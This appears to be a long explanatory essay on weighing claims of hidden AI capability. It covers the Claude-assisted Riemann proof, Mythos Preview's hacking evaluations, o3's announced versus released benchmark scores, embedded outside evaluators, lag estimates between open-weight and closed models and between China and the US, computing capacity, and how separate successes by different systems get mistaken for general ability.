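The result is certain, but Claude's contribution is less clear. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge substituted a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". Alpöge is an insider, but his statement is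 unusually believable because he was giving up much of the credit for the most famous theorem of his career.

Readers also can't tell from the proof which model found it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude. The statement that it was an unreleased research version comes from the Axios report. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents contain no procedure that a subscriber could follow with the public Claude.

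An attempt earlier in the year gives some idea of how much a collaborator may matter. An Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant points, called zeros, lie where Riemann predicted, up from the previous best bound of 41.6%. In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. The success in November could be due to a better model, Alpöge's ideas or more time, and we cannot tell which from the proof alone.

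### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking ability is harder for outsiders to check than a proof, because a developer can't safely publish its model's best hacks. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, most people had to rely on the company's account of what the model could do. Anthropic's Logan Graham predicted that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

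The British government's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator with access to the model, soon supported part of the claim. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it found that the model outperformed earlier frontier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many steps. But the institute also noted that models had already been improving quickly, so some of the gain would have come anyway.

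In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI used public evidence up to 11 June to assess how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in finding software flaws and in writing code that exploits them. It found a real and large jump in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Anthropic's partners reported many more flaws after they got Mythos Preview, but they had also started to spend far more on looking for them, which would turn up more flaws even without a better model.

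Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that, by mid-May, outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, was as good as Mythos Preview at both tasks. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview well ahead of the general GPT-5.5 model at writing exploits, but did not compare it with GPT-5.5-Cyber. If both findings are right, Anthropic did have a lead in April, and OpenAI, its main rival, mostly closed it in five weeks, much faster than Graham had predicted.

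*5 Takes on Mythos*, by foxphilip, reports that some critics think small open-weight models could do similar things to Mythos Preview with the right setup. How well a test supports this claim depends on the setup. If the small model is given the few lines of code that contain a known flaw, it only has to recognise the flaw. Mythos Preview had to find flaws in whole programs when nobody knew where they were or whether there were any. A fair test would give the small model the same starting point and count its false alarms as well as its successes.

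The critics' case grew stronger as open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7 improved. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that such progress had overtaken the argument about Mythos. That is a point about how long the lead lasted, and it is compatible with Mythos Preview having been well ahead in April. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had called too alarmist about the model, gave even odds that people had overstated its abilities, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

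### GPT-2 and o3

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said a staged release was not very useful because the work was "very easily replicable". Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, proved her right in August by releasing a model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November.

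GPT-2 could write as well as OpenAI had said. But the decision to withhold it was a poor guide to how far ahead OpenAI was, since two graduates built a comparable model in six months. A company withholds a model because of what it thinks people might do with it, and those uses can be alarming even when competitors are close behind.

The o3 case is about whether the model a company announces is the one it later sells. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, when no other model had passed 2%. ARC Prize ran o3 on the first version of its ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, and measured a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

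| Test | o3 as announced, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | 53% at medium effort |

Epoch AI and ARC Prize measured the April scores themselves. Epoch AI suggested that in December OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, which it had tuned for products.

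ARC Prize measured the December model accurately, but that model was a more expensive system that customers never received. In January 2025, OpenAI did have a model that could score 87.5% on these puzzles, but anyone who expected to have that model by the spring was wrong, even though a model called o3 did come out. The case also shows the limits of an outside test, because ARC Prize could not know what OpenAI would eventually sell.

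### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have been able to examine unreleased models more or less as employees do. Anthropic gave company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams to six people from METR, the nonprofit that had earlier reviewed its internal work. Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, but may not share customers' data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

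METR can publish what it concludes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less than METR but can still publish freely, while those in the bottom tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

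In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask it to delay publication. A delay would matter for claims about hidden models, because a finding that a model is six months ahead is of little use to outsiders if it is published six months later.

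Evaluators with this kind of access could resolve much of what the Axios report left uncertain. They could run the internal and public models on the same tasks, in the same harness, and publish the difference in results. METR works inside both companies, so it may be best able to judge whether the gap between internal and public models is similar at each, if its agreements allow the comparison.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant who doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that METR's staff will have to keep up with a large volume of internal documents while designing their own tests. He is probably right about a full audit, but comparing two models on a fixed set of tasks is a much smaller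 job. The more serious weakness is that Anthropic and OpenAI set up these arrangements voluntarily and could end them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule can be used to combine different kinds of evidence. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose someone starts out 30% confident that a company is "far ahead", meaning that its best internal model is more than six months ahead of every public model in mathematics.

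An insider then says that the company's internal model is far ahead. Suppose that the chance of hearing this is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, since employees often talk this way about a model that is only slightly better. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%.

Next, the company publishes a mathematical result that outsiders can check, and competent people try to repeat it with public models and fail. Suppose that the chance of this is 0.6 if the company is far ahead, because it might have kept the result to itself, and 0.05 if it isn't. The probability becomes

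(0.27 × 0.6) / (0.27 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.05) = 0.162 / 0.1795 ≈ 90%.

The result moves the estimate much further than the insider's statement did because the ratio between the two chances is 12 for the result and only 1.8 for the statement. The result's ratio is that high mainly because attempts to repeat it have failed. If nobody has seriously tried, a company that isn't far ahead could quite easily have published the same thing. Raising the 0.05 to 0.3 to allow for this lowers the final figure to about 61%.

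A lack of results is also evidence. With the same numbers, if a good deal of time passes without such a result, the estimate falls from 44% to about 25%, lower than it was before the insider spoke.

The calculation also assumes that the insider's statement and the published result are separate evidence, which may not be true. The Axios report appeared after OpenAI's manuscripts and the Riemann proof and mentions both, so some of its sources may have been impressed by the same results that everyone else had seen. In the extreme case, the statement adds no evidence, and the checked result alone raises the estimate from 30% to about 84%.

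## Measuring how far ahead a developer or country is

People usually state a lead in AI in months. The standard method starts from the trailing model. If that model comes out on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which a leading model scored *S* or more, the lag is *D* − *T*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

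Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared by then and Fable 5.1's result was 29 days older. The 64-day figure is how long people waited for open weights at that level, while the 93-day figure is the age of the frontier they could download in December. The second figure grows by a day every day until the next release, so an estimate made just before a release gives a longer lag than one made just after it.

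The gap in points compares the best models on a single day. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is hard to say how much 31 points matters. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that the Celsius scale does, so a point may stand for a large improvement on one part of the scale and a small one on another. The lag avoids this problem because it depends only on which model scored higher and when.

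The lag also depends on how fast the leaders were improving. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's main index for about a year after March 2023. A rival that equalled it in February 2024 would have been 11 months behind by the formula, yet level with the best model in the world. When leaders improve quickly, a model can have a short lag and still be well behind the best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but by then the best closed model was 9 points ahead of both.

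### The Epoch Capabilities Index

GPT-4 once led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates the index from 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, graduate-level science questions, hacking tasks and the Remote Labor Index, and has scores for 264 models. Epoch AI can't simply average the results, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks.

Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, as Jo and Wilson did, but treats each benchmark as if it were one question and adds a slope, *a*, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

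1/(1 + e^−a(C − d)),

where *C* is the model's capability and *d* is the capability needed to score 50%. A computer program looks for the values of *C*, *d* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 145 should score 27%, and one with a capability of 155 should score 73%. Two models that have never taken the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models link their tests.

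Epoch AI first adjusts the scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it counts 25% as zero, since a model could expect to score that by guessing. In an early version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers contained errors, so Epoch counts 57% on those tiers as full marks. It uses each model's best result across different settings and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

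The index's scale is arbitrary. It is set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, and other models are scored relative to those two. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is 6.5 points wide, almost as wide as the gaps people use the index to measure.

### Four, six or seven months

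Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of 8 points behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI's own estimate for the same period is four months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the index for each. If the open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as plausibly caught up, so a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

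The lenient rule measures how recently the frontier might have been no better than today's open-weight models. Under this rule, poor data can shorten the lag, because a model with few test results has a more uncertain score and passes more easily. Six months is the better answer as a single best guess.

The remaining month is too small to worry about. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which is 6 to 9.4 months at 14 points a year. The growth rate is also an average over nearly two years, and it comes from a later recalculation of the index that changed some scores by a point or two.

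A difference of a few points in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July, and Epoch AI scored it at 157.3. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, so the lag was 133 days, or 4.4 months. Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3 in July, which is also 4.4 months of progress at 14 points a year. But Kimi K3's 90% interval ran from 154.7 to 159.7. If its true score was at the bottom of that range, it had only matched GPT-5.2 Pro, from the previous December, and was seven months behind. If it was at the top, the lag was less than three months.

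### Why the estimates disagree

The table below gives estimates of how far open-weight models were behind closed ones in 2026. The figure from the AI Security Institute comes from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the results for hacking and furniture.

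| Month | What the estimate compares | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July | Leading Chinese open-weight models with closed ones, by the AI Security Institute | 4–7 months | NDTV |
| September | Length of the tasks that models complete half the time, by Mozilla | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| September | Reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
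| October | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months | Raschka |

The choice of tasks explains a good deal of this. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Two-thirds of these benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, hardly any tested difficult mathematics, and none tested hacking. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. Kimi K3 was also far behind the frontier in a British test of hacking skills, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

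scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is good. A company that wants a cheap coding assistant should probably pay more attention to the lower figure. It would be a poor guide for a government worried about cyberattacks.

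**Training towards known tests** can also make a trailing model look closer than it is. If a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train a model on them or on very similar ones, and some may end up in the training data by accident. One comparison from earlier in 2026 covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing the same. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

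The difference between public and private tests may be partly artificial. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty settings can make a model perform worse. Some of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models. Still, Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and gives this as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

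Interconnects AI points out that both the ECI and the US government's tests use simple, standard harnesses for coding, while developers train their models to work in elaborate ones such as Claude Code. The lag between finished products could therefore be longer or shorter than the lag between models measured in these tests. The lag is certainly longer for people who need a model small enough to run on their own machine.

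The estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing. By the AI Security Institute's measure, it has shrunk from the six to ten months that NDTV reports for most of 2025. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 analysis to four in 2026. One release can change the apparent trend. On yaroslavvb's chart, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap on record. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek-R1 came out, and Raschka puts it only 130 days behind. Open-weight models will therefore appear to be catching up if a trend line starts at V3, but may appear to be falling behind if it starts at R1.

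All these estimates compare released models, but developers on both sides may have better unreleased ones. scaling01 says Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026 and estimates that it was about as capable as Fable 5. In December, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo reached Fable 5's level on Raschka's index, 175 days after Fable 5's release. The gap would be about 280 days if counted from when Anthropic's staff could first use Mythos Preview, although Amazon may also have had Ergo for some time before releasing it.

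### China and the United States

A comparison of countries has to use the best model from each, whether it is open-weight or closed. People often treat the lag between open-weight and closed models as the lag between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But China also has closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure.

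By that standard, China was roughly three months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in December and four to five months behind on the ECI in July. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the gap at no less than four months and guessed six, reasoning that Kimi K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. None of these figures supports the claim that China has caught up in every area, or that it is years behind.

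Expressing the gap between two models as a percentage can make it sound much smaller. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model had 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every rating would lower the percentage without changing any votes. Only the difference in points matters, and a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

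China's lag can be measured backward, as the age of the American level it has reached, or forward, as the time it will take to reach today's American level. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores and predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is about twice the backward lag for Kimi K3. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 by early November, which suggests that scaling01 underestimated how fast China would catch up. But Chinese models have tended to look better on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on the ECI, so the choice of index may explain part of the difference.

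The lead among American companies changes fairly often. According to Epoch AI, no single model since GPT-4 has led the ECI for much more than three months. A company can stay ahead longer by replacing its own leading model. In Epoch AI's September scores, OpenAI held first place for six months with a series of models, from 11 December 2025 until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

### What computing capacity shows

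The American lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in model scores. One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's chips are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts that at roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

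Epoch AI had no inventory of the site's chips, so it worked from satellite pictures. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch counted and measured the cooling equipment, calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers could use. Epoch then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. It roughly checked the electricity figure against the size of the site's substation and backup generators.

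The shortage goes well beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's chips to provide roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. But Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, which satellite pictures of China would not show. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, more than 12 times what Horinger has.

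Even if we knew exactly how much computing power each country had, we couldn't tell who had the more capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. Kaplan (2026) also wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent capability gains, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models took.

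An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Horinger's chips worked together on one training run at 40% of their maximum speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. So a site with 7% of the capacity of the largest American one could train a model on the scale of most of this year's Claude models in that time. Its operators would still need Anthropic's methods and data to get the same result.

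backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Kaplan's figure undermines proposed treaties that would control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller ones may be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Kaplan was writing about most Claude models, which leaves room for the largest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair objection, and it means the figure doesn't tell us what the very best models required.

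Epoch AI's estimates for older models also show a loose connection between computing power and capability. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher on the ECI with about an eighth as many operations. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, with about one eighty-sixth as many. Epoch AI labels the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for Grok 4 to have used less computing power than either of the other two models.

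This is partly because developers now do much more after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared various models' pretraining loss, a measure of their error in predicting text, with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
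| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 and o3 had much more training in reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, so an outsider who ranked OpenAI's models by pretraining alone would have put it first, even though it scored 12 points below o3.

Computing power still matters a great deal, and Kaplan thinks it may be the most important resource in AI research. A laboratory with more of it can test more ideas and serve more customers. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which should give it a lead of about 13 months. The institute put the actual lead at about 6.5 months and attributed most of the difference to Chinese laboratories distilling American models.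 China's embassy called accusations of this kind against Moonshot entirely unfounded. The 13-month figure depends on the institute's assumptions about how computing power turns into capability. More computing power makes a country more likely to be ahead, but model scores are much better evidence of how far ahead it is.

### Falling costs help both sides

Followers can keep catching up without ever taking the lead, as Heim and Pilz explain in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2017, training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips had become cheaper and algorithms more efficient.

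Heim and Pilz identify two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that more groups can afford to reproduce a given capability, even if the company that had it first never shares its model. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model. Leaders benefit from this too, so they are usually the first to reach the next capability while others are still reproducing the last one.

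Suppose a leader always spends *R* times as much as a follower on training, and the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower can afford the leader's current capability once its cost has fallen by a factor of *R*, so the lag is ln *R* / ln *g* years. Heim and Pilz report that the price of computing halved about every two years and that the computing needed for the image test halved every nine months, which together make *g* about 3.6. A leader that spends ten times as much would stay about 22 months ahead, as long as the spending ratio and the pace of progress stayed the same.

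If costs fell tenfold each year instead, the same leader would be only 12 months ahead. The follower would still have a tenth of the budget and be just as far behind in what it could train on any given day. A shorter lag therefore does not prove that a follower is gaining on the leader. thezvi made this point about Kimi K3, writing that China was fewer months behind than before but that "the months are denser now".

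Heim and Pilz's basic model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms and that budgets stay fixed. In practice, leaders have often raised their spending faster than others and kept their best methods secret, which lengthens their lead. If algorithms now matter as much as Kaplan believes, secrecy about them may matter more than the number of chips. Followers can close the gap by distilling the leaders' models or downloading any that the leaders publish. They also catch up wherever performance has a ceiling. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvement has almost no value.

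A claim that only a few companies have some capability needs a date. In June 2026, nobody could download a model as good as Claude Fable 5 by Artificial Analysis's measure. By 4 November such a model was available to download, so anyone repeating the claim in December would have been right only if they meant Fable 5.2.

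## How narrow successes come to look like general ability

A research version of Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model has settled the Navier–Stokes problem, Waymo's self-driving software has driven taxis through city traffic, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of proteins. When these successes are listed without the systems' names, a listener could easily conclude that one machine has the abilities of a mathematician, a driver and a biochemist. Premise 2 of the claim that advanced AI is here but unevenly distributed was that the *same* system does enough other things to count as general. A list of successes by different systems doesn't support that premise, however long it is.

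### From every task to one system

"For every task, some AI can do it" doesn't imply "some AI can do every task". Logicians call this mistaken inference a quantifier shift, because it swaps "every" and "some". Similarly, every room in a hotel can have a key that opens it without the hotel having a master key. The reverse inference is valid, since a master key would open every room.

Here are some invented scores out of 100 for three systems on three tasks.

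| | Translating a contract | Reading an X-ray | Fixing a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 30 | 20 |
| System B | 25 | 95 | 35 |
| System C | 38 | 15 | 95 |
| Best score | 95 | 95 | 95 |

No system scores above 40 on more than one task, yet a press release could truthfully report that AI scores 95 on all three. To find out how good a single system is across the board, take each system's worst score and pick the highest. The worst scores are 20, 25 and 15, so the answer is 25. The press release does this in the opposite order, taking the best score on each task first, and gets 95. For any table of scores,

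best system's (worst task) ≤ worst task's (best system).

The two sides are equal if one system is best at everything. Otherwise the right-hand side may be much higher, and people usually quote that figure.

English makes the error easy because "AI" is a mass noun, like "water" or "medicine". "AI can translate contracts" and "AI can read X-rays" may be true of two different systems, but "AI can translate contracts and read X-rays" sounds like a description of one. Medicine can cure malaria and lower blood pressure, but people rarely assume that one drug does both. Replacing "AI" with "some AI system" in each claim usually shows that they may be about different systems.

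The phrase "unevenly distributed" hides the same step. It suggests that general ability already exists somewhere and only needs sharing out, like water that one village has more of than another. If everyone had systems A, B and C, they would be better off, but nobody would have a system that scored above 25 on all three tasks.

The table is an extreme case, because today's leading models are much broader than A, B or C. One of them may be general by some reasonable standard, but anyone who claims this needs evidence about that particular model.

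### The Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof five days after Greg Brockman's "AGI era" remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) credits the proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which the company had been training only since 28 August. About 10,000 agents running at once found the proof in 88 hours. Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it.

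Some news reports credited Astra with all of this. The summary of ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) names Astra as the solver, although the article itself mentions an unreleased model and reproduces OpenAI's post saying so. UNN's *ChatGPT 6 claims to have solved one of the millennium’s major mathematical mysteries* also credits Astra. Someone who read only these reports would think a model on sale to the public had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

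The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published that week, warns against this confusion. It accepts the proof as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, but not as a demonstration of what Astra can do. The proof also can't have been the basis for Brockman's remark, because the agents didn't finish it until 5 September.

A reader who combines the two models imagines a system with the internal model's mathematical ability and Astra's availability, but no such system existed in September. The internal model may well be broad too, since OpenAI reports unprecedented results on its benchmarks in general. But the public couldn't use that model, and the announcement doesn't give its results outside mathematics, which would be needed to support a claim of generality.

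### Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

The AGI Society compares Astra with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. Some test conversation or creativity, such as Alan Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers can't explain. Others are practical, such as the Coffee Test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

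Astra did well on some of what these proposals cover. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the column for Astra's results contains only "Prior GPT evidence". Using that evidence also credits Astra with other systems' results. This is more reasonable than crediting it with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a new model usually keeps its predecessor's abilities, but there are exceptions. Claude Opus 5, for example, did worse than Opus 4.8 on one of the Witness puzzle games.

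The assessment also collects scores that do belong to Astra alone.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working through typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
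| AutomationBench | Workflows of many steps | 41.4% |

These scores are the right kind of evidence for premise 2 because they all come from the same model. They show that Astra is a broad system with uneven results. They don't rank its abilities, however, since 41% on a hard test may be a greater achievement than 90% on an easy one.

### Best results, single benchmarks and human help

Charts of AI progress often plot the best score that any model had reached on each benchmark by a given date. They show what is possible on each test, but if five curves pass 90%, the top scores may come from five different models, none of which scores above 90% on all five tests.

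Luck raises such curves further. Suppose ten systems are equally good, each with a true score of 60, and chance moves each result up or down by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The best of the ten will score about 68 on average, and a different system will probably come first on the next test. Repeated attempts by one system have a similar effect. A system that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and an audience that sees only the success may think the system is reliable.

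OpenAI's September project also had several targets. Its agents started on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions with a $1 million prize each, and a few others. After they solved a question about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, the related Navier–Stokes problem looked promising, so OpenAI moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. These included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November. OpenAI's agents might have proved it with more time, but the two results came from different companies' models, so they aren't evidence that one system can do both.

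**Treating one benchmark as a test of a whole field** also overstates generality. According to ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore an environment, build a model of how it works, set goals, and plan. We can't tell from a near-perfect score whether a model can translate a contract or notice that a client is upset. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh calls these skills "a very specific part of AGI" and doubts that there will ever be a single test for all of AGI.

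Even Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that AGI has arrived, share some of this worry. They point out that when a person passes a law exam, we reasonably assume that she can also answer related questions and has the ordinary competence of an adult. That assumption can fail for a model, because its developers may have trained it closely on the types of question in the exam. An accurate score on a benchmark designed for people can therefore be a poor guide to a model's breadth.

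**Uncounted human help** can make a system look more general than it is, because people supply the abilities it lacks. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. In the Navier–Stokes project, the help was more open. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, decided which problems deserved more computing power, and used Codex to gather each group's most useful ideas to pass on to the others. OpenAI acknowledges that the group that found the proof had received such guidance.

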